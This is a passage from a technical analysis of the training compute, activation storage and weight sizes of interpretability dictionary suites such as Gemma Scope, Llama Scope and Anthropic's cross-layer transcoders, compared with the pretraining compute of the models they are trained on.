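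About 82 per cent of the suite's total compute went on the second and later sparsity settings (calculated). One good reason to train several is that a developer using JumpReLU sets the penalty λ but can't set L0 directly, and the resulting L0 varies by site and layer. Another is that there is no agreed measure of how good a dictionary is. For each size, Lieberum and colleagues therefore used several settings to plot a curve showing how much worse the language model's predictions get, at different values of L0, when a reconstruction replaces the real activation.

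Dense training takes the same amount of arithmetic at every point on the curve, whether the dictionary's L0 is 10 or 425. Runs at different sparsities can share the work of reading activations from disk, but not the training itself. Each extra setting for the 9B core therefore uses another 1.4 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* aims to make one dictionary work well at several sparsities, which would make most of this repetition unnecessary. Training everything in the table just once would take 2.7 per cent instead of 14.9, provided each run took no more compute than before (calculated).

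The six 1M dictionaries also use a large share of the compute. Assuming five settings each, they account for 30 of roughly 2,400 runs but 27 per cent of the compute. A 1M dictionary has eight times as many latents as a 131K one and was trained on twice as many tokens, so it takes 16 times as much compute at the same site. Training one 1M dictionary on the 9B model takes 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about twice as much as training a separate 16K dictionary for each of the 126 combinations of layer and site. These figures are calculated too.

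Lieberum and colleagues found that, all else equal, wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. They are less sure that the extra latents are useful, because the sparsity penalty may encourage a wide dictionary to learn common combinations of features it already has instead of new features. The comparison between widths is itself a research result, but a team that only wants to trace circuits may have little use for 1M-latent dictionaries at three layers.

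### Each model's own share

The 15 per cent is the compute used to train dictionaries for three sizes of model, divided by the pretraining compute of only one of them. Dividing the compute for each model's dictionaries by that model's own pretraining compute gives very different percentages. These percentages are all calculated, with the chat-tuned set counted under 9B.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | One pass | All its dictionaries |
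|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.9% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.4% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | Not covered | 0.05% |

The smaller model's dictionaries took nearly half as much compute as the model itself. Almost half of that compute went to the 1M dictionaries at three layers, so the total depends heavily on the assumption of five settings. The 3.9 per cent for one pass doesn't depend on any assumption about settings, and it is still 2.7 times the 9B model's figure.

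Relative to pretraining, the 2B model's dictionaries took more compute because Google trained that model on a quarter as many tokens as the 9B model, while Lieberum and colleagues trained both models' dictionaries on the same 4 or 8 billion. The expansion factor doesn't explain the difference, since it is lower for the 2B model's larger core dictionaries (28, compared with 37 for the 9B model). If Google had also trained the 2B model on 8 trillion tokens, one pass would have used about 1.0 per cent as much compute as pretraining (calculated).

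Both percentages are low partly because the models were trained for a long time. According to *Gemma 2*, the 2B and 9B models were trained on more than 50 times the number of tokens that scaling laws predict is best for a fixed compute budget. If Google had trained them on a fiftieth as many, the same pass would have used 71 per cent as much compute as pretraining the 9B model and almost twice as much as pretraining the 2B model (calculated). A low ratio can therefore mean that the dictionaries took little compute, or just that pretraining took a lot for the model's size.

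The 27B model has dictionaries at only three of its 46 layers. Training a 131K dictionary at every layer and site would have taken 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP per sparsity setting, or 0.4 per cent of the model's pretraining compute (calculated). That is about a fifth more than one pass over the 9B model, so training compute alone doesn't explain why Lieberum and colleagues covered so little of the 27B model. According to Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the successor suite covers every layer of a 27B model.

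### Runs without released weights

Lieberum and colleagues trained more dictionaries than they released. For example, they ran hyperparameter sweeps, partly to choose the bandwidth, a setting that controls how JumpReLU's thresholds learn. They don't report how many runs the sweeps took or how long the runs were.

The technical report gives a single learning rate, 7 × 10^-5, for all training runs, but Google at first also uploaded some dictionaries trained at other rates. In *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, Aric proposed deleting one for this reason. For layer 20 of the 9B model, every size except 1M has a note from Google about removing such dictionaries. Training every size again at a second learning rate, with five sparsity settings, would have used about 0.4 per cent of the 9B model's pretraining compute (calculated).

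A few other items are small as well:

- A related study compared JumpReLU with two other designs, using 131K dictionaries at all three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The other two designs would add about 0.2 per cent of the 9B model's pretraining compute per sparsity setting.
- Running the language models to produce the activations would add another 0.2 per cent, if Lieberum and colleagues did it once for each model and saved the results. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, short enough that the 2N rule should be fairly accurate.
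- Google also has experimental dictionaries for the 2B model's embeddings, which aren't in the published list.

Both percentages are calculated.

If the assumed settings are right and "about 15 per cent" means less than 15.5, the published total has room for about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP beyond the released dictionaries. That is enough for 60 full-length 131K runs on the 9B model, compared with over 700 that Google released (calculated). So Lieberum and colleagues either did little tuning at full length or left most of it out of the total. Alternatively, the 1M dictionaries may have had fewer than five settings, and each setting fewer would make room for another 79 such runs. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

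How Lieberum and colleagues calculated their total is also unknown. They may have used a FLOP rule or started from the time the chips were in use. If they used chip time, they seem unlikely to have multiplied it by the chips' peak speed. At the 50.8 per cent utilisation they report, a total of 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP at peak speed would mean only 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP of actual training, less than the 4.4 × 10^22 that the core dictionaries alone need under the 12dM rule (both calculated).

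## Storing activations or recomputing them

To train a dictionary, a developer can run the language model over the text once and save its activations to disk, or generate them on the fly by running the model during each training run and discarding the activations after use. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations for Gemma Scope, while He and colleagues generated theirs on the fly for Llama Scope. Running Gemma 2 9B again for every dictionary would have taken more compute than training the dictionaries did.

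### A megabyte for every token

A suite that covers s sites in each of L layers needs L × s vectors of length d for every token. If each number takes b bytes, the space needed is:

bytes = L × s × d × b × T_S

In the formula, b is 4 at 32-bit precision and 2 at 16-bit precision. The formula doesn't include the dictionary size or the number of sparsity settings, so one stored copy can be used for any number of dictionaries at the same sites. Transcoders need the MLP's input as well as its output, so they add a site.

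Text takes almost no space to store. He and colleagues count 2 bytes for a token of text and 8 KB for one of its activations, which is 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each. Two bytes is slightly too few for Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 entries needs 17 bits, but using 3 or 4 bytes would not change the comparison much. Llama Scope uses four vectors in each of 32 layers, from the three usual sites and the MLP input. Together these take 1 MiB per token, about half a million times as much as the text (calculated).

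For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues stored everything at 32-bit precision, so one activation of length 3,584 takes 14,336 bytes and 8 billion take 104 TiB (calculated). The published figure for a single layer and site of Gemma 2 9B is about 100 TiB.

Lieberum and colleagues' published estimate for storing activations from all layers and sites of the 2B and 9B models is about 17 PiB. The formula gives 18.4 PiB, of which 13.4 PiB is for the 9B model. The difference may be due to rounding, since multiplying the rounded 100 TiB by 126 for the 9B model and adding the 2B model's share gives 17.4 PiB.

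The full amount on disk was about 20 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the difference to the dictionaries that needed 16 billion tokens, the 27B model, and a generous buffer of spare tokens. The longer runs, the 27B model, the chat-tuned model and the inputs for the 2B transcoders add about 2.1 PiB (calculated), bringing the total to between 19 and 20.5 PiB before any buffer, so the formula and the published figures agree well.

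### Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes

McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, almost five times the 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) for the first suite.

The technical paper doesn't give a token count or a precision, but it says that training largely followed the method of the first suite, so 8 billion tokens and 32-bit numbers are reasonable assumptions. Google's published dimensions for Gemma 3 range from 18 layers of width 640 to 62 layers of width 5,376. Activations from the three usual sites and the MLP input take a calculated 10 MB per token across the five base models, or 80 petabytes for 8 billion tokens. The 27B model accounts for half of that.

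This leaves about 30 petabytes for the chat-tuned models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a chat version of every dictionary trained on a base model. Training those versions on as many tokens as the originals would have brought the total to 160 petabytes, while about 3 billion tokens each would match the published figure (both calculated). The smaller token count is plausible because the chat versions start from dictionaries that are already trained.

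Other combinations fit just as well. At 16-bit precision, 110 petabytes would hold activations for 11 billion tokens for each of the ten models (calculated). The announcement also refers to "data", which could include more than activations. We can therefore use the formula to check that the published figure is reasonable, but not to work out how many tokens each dictionary was trained on. Estimates of the suite's training compute depend on the same unknown number.

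### Fewer bytes per number

Precision is the easiest factor in the formula to change. Storing activations as 16-bit numbers would have halved Gemma Scope's 20 PiB without changing the number of tokens or sites.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) compress activations further in *CLT-Forge*, their software for training cross-layer transcoders. It rounds each activation to an 8-bit integer, with a separate scale factor for each layer, and then applies zstd, a general-purpose compression method. They report that this reduces storage by up to 3.6 times, with a reconstruction error of 12.5 per cent. The original numbers must be 16-bit, since going from 32 to 8 bits would save a factor of 4 even without zstd. A 3.6-fold reduction from 16 bits leaves about 4.4 bits per number, which would reduce Gemma Scope's activations to 2.8 PiB (both calculated).

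It's unclear how much harm the compression error does, because Draye and colleagues don't compare transcoders trained on compressed activations with ones trained on the originals. Their transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B explains about 75 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the dictionary itself already loses a good deal of information. But errors in the training data could affect which latents it learns, and a reconstruction score might not show that.

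Their example of the saving is also hard to reproduce. They say that compression reduced the stored activations for a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. That is a factor of 5, and a factor of 3.6 would leave 5.5 TB. The 20 TB looks low too. With 16 layers of width 2,048, and both an input and an output for each MLP, the formula gives 39 TB at 16 bits. Twenty would fit if the figure covered only one vector per layer. (The 5.5 and 39 TB are calculated.)

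zstd produces smaller files than LZ4, a lighter compression method, but writing them takes longer. Draye and colleagues argue that the slower writing is often worthwhile because a team writes the activations once and reads them many times.

### Llama Scope's design and training compute

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, eight for each layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Half have 32,768 latents ("32K"), or 8 times the model's dimension, and the other half have 131,072 ("128K"), or 32 times. Each dictionary's name gives its layer, site and expansion factor, so L15R-8x is the smaller residual-stream dictionary at layer 15.

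On the model card, He and colleagues advise against using the larger attention dictionaries because many of their latents are inactive. They suggest that attention outputs may not contain enough features to fill dictionaries of that size, but they aren't sure. Those 32 dictionaries account for a fifth of the suite's weights and, if all the dictionaries were trained on the same number of tokens, a fifth of its training compute (calculated).

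The model card names the training text, the public dataset SlimPajama, but doesn't give the number of tokens or the GPU time, so the total compute is unknown. Under the 12dM rule, training takes 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token for a 32K dictionary and 6.4 × 10^9 for a 128K one. The suite has 128 of each, so training it takes about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP per billion tokens. Meta pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so each billion tokens of dictionary training adds 0.14 per cent to R. All the FLOP figures and the percentage are calculated.

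Other projects on similar models indicate likely token counts. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes dictionaries with 131,072 latents for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 500 million tokens with a single GPU. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses 150 million tokens per dictionary for Llama 3 8B, at six layers with six sparsity settings each. Training all of Llama Scope would take 0.07 per cent of pretraining compute at 500 million tokens per dictionary, 0.02 per cent at 150 million, and 1.1 per cent at the 8 billion that Lieberum and colleagues used for most of their dictionary sizes. These percentages are calculated and exclude the compute for producing activations.

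GPU time is harder to estimate. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training one dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on A100s. If each dictionary in Llama Scope had taken that long, the suite would have needed about 30,000 GPU-hours (calculated). But a second dictionary in the same work, trained on the same text for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 352 GPU-hours, although it had the same expansion factor on a narrower model and should have needed less arithmetic. Differences in software or hardware use can evidently outweigh differences in size, so the 30,000 hours could be several times too high or too low.

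### How often the model has to run

A full forward pass of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which is 10 times as much as training a 32K dictionary on the token and 2.5 times as much as training a 128K one (calculated). If a team runs the model separately for every dictionary, most of the compute goes into producing activations.

The ratio follows from two rules already used, 2N for the forward pass and 12dM for dictionary training. With N ≈ 12Ld² it simplifies to:

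forward pass / dictionary training ≈ 2N / 12dM ≈ 2L / e

Regenerating activations therefore takes relatively more compute when the model is deep and the dictionaries are small. For Llama Scope, the formula gives 8 and 2 instead of 10 and 2.5 because the model has more weights than assumed in the estimate.

Two changes reduce the compute. First, training a dictionary at layer 5 requires nothing from layer 6 onwards, so the team can stop the forward pass there. Averaged over all layers, this saves a little more than half of the forward-pass compute. Second, the team can train several dictionaries on the same activations at once. The table shows how both changes would affect Llama Scope's compute per billion tokens. A partial pass stops at the layer whose activations the dictionary is trained on. All figures are calculated.

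| Arrangement | FLOP for producing activations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One full pass for all 256 dictionaries | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
| One partial pass per layer, for eight dictionaries | 2.3 × 10^20 | 0.03% |
| One partial pass per dictionary | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.26% |
| One full pass per dictionary | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.57% |
| Dictionary training, for comparison | 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.14% |

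The first arrangement adds almost no FLOP, but all 256 dictionaries must fit in GPU memory at once. Ordinary 32-bit training with the Adam optimiser stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages at 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per weight. The whole suite therefore needs 2.7 TB, or 35 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting the language model. The eight dictionaries of a single layer need 86 GB, which would fit on two of these GPUs (all calculated). A small team could therefore work through the model layer by layer and use far less compute on forward passes than on dictionary training. The Llama Scope model card doesn't make clear how many dictionaries shared each forward pass.

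Sharing a pass also means choosing every dictionary's settings in advance. Lieberum and colleagues accept that generating activations on the fly would be better if the exact hyperparameters were known beforehand. But they wanted to try different sparsities separately from other settings, and to retrain dictionaries whenever they liked. Without stored activations, a team has to run the model again for each new experiment.

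Even with partial passes, recomputing activations separately for each of Gemma Scope's core 9B dictionaries would have taken roughly as much compute as the published total for the whole suite. One full pass per dictionary takes 2N × T_S FLOP, which is T_S / (3 × T_pre) of the pretraining compute whatever the size of the model. For 8 billion tokens and Gemma 2 9B, that is 0.03 per cent. The core of the suite has about 1,390 dictionaries for the 9B model, counting every sparsity setting. Full passes for all of them would have taken 36 per cent of the model's pretraining compute, and partial passes about 16 per cent. Training those dictionaries took 8.5 per cent. All these percentages are calculated, using the numbers of settings inferred from Google's released files.

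Unlike a dictionary trained on one layer, a cross-layer transcoder reads from every layer, so a single forward pass supplies all of its input. It also has many more weights than a typical dictionary. For the Llama-3.2-1B transcoder of Draye and colleagues, the forward pass would take only about 2 per cent as much arithmetic as dense training (calculated). Even so, they found that reading stored activations was faster than computing them on the fly. Because creating the files takes time, storage saves time overall only after a certain number of reuses, or sooner if several machines create the files in parallel. A team that plans to train one cross-layer transcoder once has little reason to store activations.

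### Is storage ten times cheaper?

Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expect this to hold in general but don't give the prices they used.

The test below assumes that a GPU costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. It also assumes that a hard drive costs $20 per terabyte and lasts five years, or about 1.1 cents per terabyte per day, and that rented cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. The resulting costs are for one terabyte of 32-bit activations from Gemma 2 9B.

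| Option | Cost per terabyte |
|---|---|
| Own drives, 10 days | $0.11 |
| Own drives, 100 days | $1.10 |
| Rented storage, 10 days | $6.67 |
| Rented storage, 100 days | $66.67 |
| Regenerating one site with a full pass | $1.79 |
| Regenerating all 126 sites with one pass | $0.014 |

At these prices, the claim holds only if a team owns its drives and regenerates a single site. Storing the activations for ten days is then about 16 times cheaper than regenerating them. At 100 days, storage is only 1.6 times cheaper, and the cost of servers, electricity and spare copies could easily remove that advantage. With rented storage, even ten days costs more than regenerating the site.

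If one pass regenerates the activations at every site, the claim is wrong by a wide margin. A terabyte then holds the activations for only about half a million tokens, which a GPU can process in 24 seconds. But this comparison favours regeneration too much, because it ignores the time needed to move the activations to the chips that train the dictionaries. At that speed one GPU would produce 41 GB of activations per second, and moving them would probably take longer than computing them (calculated).

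The claim is much more plausible for a whole project. Separate full passes for the roughly 1,390 dictionaries would cost about $220,000, while 100 days of storage on the team's own drives would cost about $17,000. Storing was therefore probably the right decision for a company with its own data centres and many dictionaries to train. Renting the same space would cost about $1 million, so recomputing would be cheaper for a group that had to rent the disks.

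Storing activations also becomes more economical as models get wider, because compute per token grows with L × d² while stored bytes grow only with L × d. With three sites per layer at 32-bit precision, each stored byte saves about 2d FLOP if one forward pass regenerates all the activations. Doubling the width therefore doubles the compute each byte saves, at the same disk price per byte.

### Who has the disks

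He and colleagues reply that academic groups lack the disk space to store activations. The figure they mention, 2 TB, doesn't make the point very well. At 8 KB per activation, it is enough for about 250 million tokens at one layer and site, and most university groups could afford a 2 TB drive. *DLM-Scope*'s 150 million tokens would take even less, 1.2 TB per layer at 16 bits. (Both amounts are calculated.)

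The objection is much stronger for a full suite. At 1 MiB per token, storing Llama Scope's activations would take about 1 petabyte per billion tokens, and 2 TB would hold fewer than 2 million tokens. A group could reduce this to 33 TB per billion tokens by storing one layer at a time, training that layer's eight dictionaries and deleting the files. This would require one partial pass per layer (all figures calculated). The group could also retrain a dictionary while its layer's files were still on disk.

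The disks must be fast as well as large, and Lieberum and colleagues say that a team without fast disks should generate activations on the fly. One training run at the 131K size needs more than 1 GiB per second. Smaller dictionaries need data faster because they take less arithmetic per activation. A 16K dictionary takes an eighth as much, so on the same chips it could use up to 10 GiB per second (calculated). Training six 131K dictionaries at once on the same site would need over 7 GiB per second (calculated) if each read the data separately.

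Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training runs so that the disks need to deliver each batch only once, however many sparsity settings are in training. Several servers for each layer and site read different parts of the data into a buffer, and all the runs at that site take their batches from it.

The runs train at different speeds because some crash and others have larger dictionaries. A run that falls behind can get its missed batches when the servers go through the dataset again. As a result, different runs may see different data, or the same data in a different order. This slightly weakens any comparison between sparsity settings, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

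Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so developers shuffle together activations from many texts before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million. For the 9B model, a group at one site takes up about 13 GiB (calculated), and a team generating activations during training would have to keep that group in memory.

The two policies have become less separate in practice. According to *Example setups of Llamascopium*, the Llama Scope team's current software can generate activations either in advance, as an optional first step, or during training.

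### The finished weights

A team can delete the activations after training, but it has to keep the dictionaries, which are much smaller. A dictionary has 2dM weights and its training data has d × T_S numbers, so at equal precision the dictionary takes 2M / T_S times as much space as the activations. For 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens, that is about one part in 30,000 (calculated).

Compared with the language model, a suite is large. One dictionary is about e/6 times the size of its layer, so with s × r dictionaries per layer:

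suite weights / model weights ≈ s × r × e / 6

Llama Scope uses two expansion factors, 8 and 32, at each of four sites, so s × r × e is 4 × (8 + 32) = 160, and the estimate is 27 times the model's weight count. The exact count is 172 billion weights, about 21 times the model's. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the embeddings and Llama's larger MLPs. At 16-bit precision, the suite takes 344 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model. These ratios and sizes are all calculated.

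Few users need all of it at once. Tracing circuits with the 32 smaller transcoders requires loading 17 GB, about the size of the model itself, and both fit easily on one 80 GB GPU. The 32 larger transcoders take 69 GB, so they and the model slightly exceed that GPU's memory (both transcoder sizes are calculated).

Published weight counts, like published dictionary counts, depend on how many sparsity settings are included. Lieberum and colleagues report hundreds of billions of parameters for Gemma Scope. The calculated total is 224 billion with one sparsity setting per dictionary and about 1.25 trillion with every setting, using the same assumed numbers of settings as before. Storing 1.25 trillion parameters at 32-bit precision would take 5 TB, about 1/4,500 of the space the activations need.

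McDougall and colleagues report over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. The SAEs that cover every layer of the five base models have a calculated total of 1.03 trillion parameters, counting one sparsity setting and no transcoders. Adding the second setting, both kinds of transcoder and the chat versions would bring the calculated total to about 7 trillion, or 28 TB at 32-bit precision. The published number may therefore cover only part of the release, although "over 1 trillion" is true of both totals.

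## What Anthropic has published about cost

Anthropic has not published the sizes of its Claude models, so nobody outside the company can calculate R for them. But its researchers have claimed that finding every feature in a model would take much more compute than training it did. They have also estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which works out at 1.2 and 1.6 per cent of the models' pretraining compute (calculated).

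### Three dictionaries on one layer

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly to save compute. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so a dictionary with the same number of latents needs fewer weights.

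About 2 per cent of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which had only about 12 million live latents. Going from 4 to 34 million latents made the dictionary eight times larger but gave it only 4.3 times as many live latents (calculated). By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the arithmetic in each dense step on the largest dictionary was for dead latents. Some of these may have been rarely active rather than dead, because the test used a sample of 10 million tokens.

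Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and the number of training steps to find the combination with the lowest training loss at each compute budget. That loss fell roughly as a power law as compute grew. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. If both grew at the same rate, a hundred times the compute would allow ten times the latents and ten times the steps. Because latents grow faster, the best combination would have slightly more than ten times the latents and slightly fewer than ten times the steps (calculated).

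Anthropic's researchers used this result to choose the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary, but they warn that the trend may change at larger budgets. The loss is also only a proxy for how well people can understand the latents, and the researchers have little confidence that it is the best one.

Templeton and colleagues don't report the model's size, the number of training tokens or the FLOP for any of the three dictionaries, or the compute used in the sweeps. They left the units off some plots for safety and competitive reasons. The 12dM rule gives 4.0 × 10^8 × d FLOP per token for the largest dictionary, but they don't report the width d either. With invented values of 8,000 for d and 10 billion for the token count, training it would take 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of Gemma Scope's total (both calculated). The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

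### The claim about finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They think finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms.

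*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no calculation to support its claim about the compute needed to find all of a model's features, and it doesn't estimate how many features there are. It presents evidence that its dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34M dictionary.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one appearance in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion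 live latents.

A larger dictionary also needs more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the tokens needed grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion on one layer would take about 7,000 times as much compute, if the share of dead latents stayed the same (calculated). The claim is therefore plausible if the goal is a separate latent for every rare concept.

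It isn't clear that anyone needs a complete dictionary. A model can represent a rare concept by combining common ones. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. There is also no obvious point at which a dictionary is complete. Their 1M dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, their 4M dictionary has two, and their 34M dictionary has eleven. They doubt whether "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem.

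The claim is compatible with Gemma Scope's much lower compute use, because Lieberum and colleagues trained modest-sized dictionaries on every layer and didn't try to find every feature. One pass over Gemma 2 9B took 1.4 per cent of the model's pretraining compute.

Templeton and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the cost of training. One is to use less compute per latent, perhaps by splitting the dictionary among experts, as Mudide and colleagues later did with some loss of quality. The other is to learn rare features from less data, possibly by using gradients from the language model.

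### Cross-layer transcoders for every MLP

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on every layer of a model instead of just one. They trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model called 18L and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder covers every MLP in its model, so a single training run produces the dictionaries for all of them.

| Model | Latents across all layers | Tokens for the largest run | Average L0 of the largest | Reconstruction error of the largest |
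|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 300,000 to 10 million | About 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million | About 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |

These counts are totals across all layers, whereas the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet are at a single layer. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its largest transcoder has about 590,000 latents for each of the other 17 layers (calculated).

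Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error and easier-to-interpret latents, but even the largest missed much of what the MLPs compute. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced 18L's MLPs with the 10M transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. The test excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

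Anthropic increased the number of training steps slightly less than in proportion to the number of latents, which fits the earlier scaling result. It describes this choice as a rough best guess based on earlier experiments, not a precise scaling law.

### Estimates for Gemma 2

*Circuit Tracing* briefly estimates in its appendix what it would cost to train a cross-layer transcoder on each of two Gemma 2 models. The runs are hypothetical, so there are no results to show how good the transcoders would be. The first four rows of the table are published figures, and the rest are calculated.

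| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Training FLOP | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| H100 GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 210 | 3,844 |
| Latents per layer | 77,000 | 119,000 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| One Gemma Scope pass, for comparison | 3.9% | 1.4% |

The published hours and FLOP are consistent. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, it would do 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP in 210 hours and 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 3,844 hours (calculated).

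The published FLOP estimates also fit the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. Each latent has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors in the 26-layer 2B model, or 21.5 in the 42-layer 9B model. Counting all these vectors gives 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP for the 2B model and 7.3 × 10^21 for the 9B model, each about 5 per cent above the published estimate (all calculated). Ameisen and colleagues must therefore have assumed dense training, which does not skip zeros.

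At $2 per GPU-hour, the price assumed earlier to compare storage with recomputing, the runs would cost about $420 and $7,700 (calculated). Many university groups could afford this if the runs work the first time and the chips reach 50 per cent utilisation.

High utilisation is harder to reach with a cross-layer transcoder than with an ordinary transcoder. Anthropic's training code spreads the latents over many chips. Each chip computes a partial prediction from its own latents, and the chips then add up their predictions over the network. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of each of the model's L MLPs, so its chips send L times as much data for the same amount of arithmetic per chip. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues advise spending more time on optimising the network operations.

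The GPU price also leaves out storage. Ameisen and colleagues save activations to a distributed file system before training. For the 9B run, the inputs and outputs of 42 MLPs over 3 billion tokens would take 1.8 petabytes at 16-bit precision. At $20 per terabyte per month, that much storage would cost about $36,000 a month, nearly five times as much as the GPU time (all calculated). Shuffling the data is also difficult. Anthropic's engineers write that they could at first shuffle all their SAE training data on a single GPU, but later had more than would fit in memory. Generating the activations during training instead of storing them would add less than 1 per cent to the training compute (calculated).

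### How far the comparison with Gemma Scope goes

For the 9B model, the cross-layer transcoder and one Gemma Scope pass have almost the same ratio, but the transcoder covers only the MLPs, while the pass covers three sites with two dictionary sizes at each. The transcoder's 119,000 latents per layer are close to the 131,072 in one of Gemma Scope's larger core dictionaries.

The number of training tokens differs more. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for each of the larger core dictionaries, compared with 1 and 3 billion in the estimates. At 8 billion tokens, the cross-layer transcoders would take 9.7 per cent of the 2B model's pretraining compute and 4.1 per cent of the 9B model's (calculated). That is 2.5 to 3 times the compute of a Gemma Scope pass, although the transcoders cover only one site instead of three.

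The estimates also assume one sparsity setting and one successful run. Gemma Scope seems to have six settings for most of its larger 9B dictionaries, and training at six settings would raise the 9B figure from 1.6 to 9.3 per cent (calculated).

Most of the cross-layer design's extra compute comes from its additional decoders. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents, trained on the same tokens, would take 0.18 per cent of pretraining compute for the 2B model and 0.15 per cent for the 9B model. The cross-layer design takes about 7 times as much for the 2B model and 11 times as much for the 9B model (all calculated).

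Ameisen and colleagues argue that the extra compute is worthwhile. They report that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders do better than ordinary ones on some measures and about as well on others, because they need far fewer latents to reach the same performance. Cross-layer transcoders also make circuits shorter. In one example about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a 10M cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents. The ordinary transcoders took less compute to train, so this example doesn't compare the two methods at equal compute.

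Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented sparse kernels, but they estimate that these could cut FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the 9B model, the maximum saving would reduce the ratio from 1.6 to about 0.07 per cent (calculated). One obstacle is that their method for training JumpReLU also gives gradients to inactive latents, and skipping those gradients would change the training. They think this may not matter but haven't tested it.

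### What can be calculated for Claude

Even a rough ratio is impossible to calculate for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the model's width, its depth, and the numbers of pretraining and dictionary training tokens are unknown.

There is more to work with for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Ameisen and colleagues give both the number of latents and the number of training tokens. Suppose that the model has the standard shape, with about 12Ld² weights. A cross-layer transcoder with M_total latents across all layers has roughly M_total × d × L/2 weights, so depth almost cancels:

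R ≈ M_total × T_S / (24 × d × T_pre)

This formula gives 2.2 per cent for the Gemma 2 9B estimate, compared with 1.6 per cent from the model's real dimensions, mainly because Gemma 2 has more weights than a model of the standard shape. Depth cancels out of the formula only because the total number of latents is fixed, rather than the number per layer.

For the 30M transcoder and its 16 billion tokens, R still depends on two unknowns, the model's width and the number of tokens it was pretrained on. With invented values of 4,096 for the width and 10 trillion for the pretraining tokens, the calculated R would be 49 per cent, or 12 per cent if both values were doubled. Neither figure is an estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the range could easily be wider.

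Anthropic's 30M transcoder has six times as many latents as the one proposed for Gemma 2 9B, and Ameisen and colleagues trained it on 5.3 times as many tokens. Training a transcoder that large on Gemma 2 9B, with that many tokens, would take 32 times the compute in the published estimate, or 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of the model's pretraining compute and more than three times the total for Gemma Scope (all calculated). The 1.6 per cent estimate is therefore for a fairly small cross-layer transcoder.

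## How the ratio changes with model width and depth

On a larger model, R can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what the developer keeps fixed. Writing the expansion factor as M/d in the short formula makes this easier to see:

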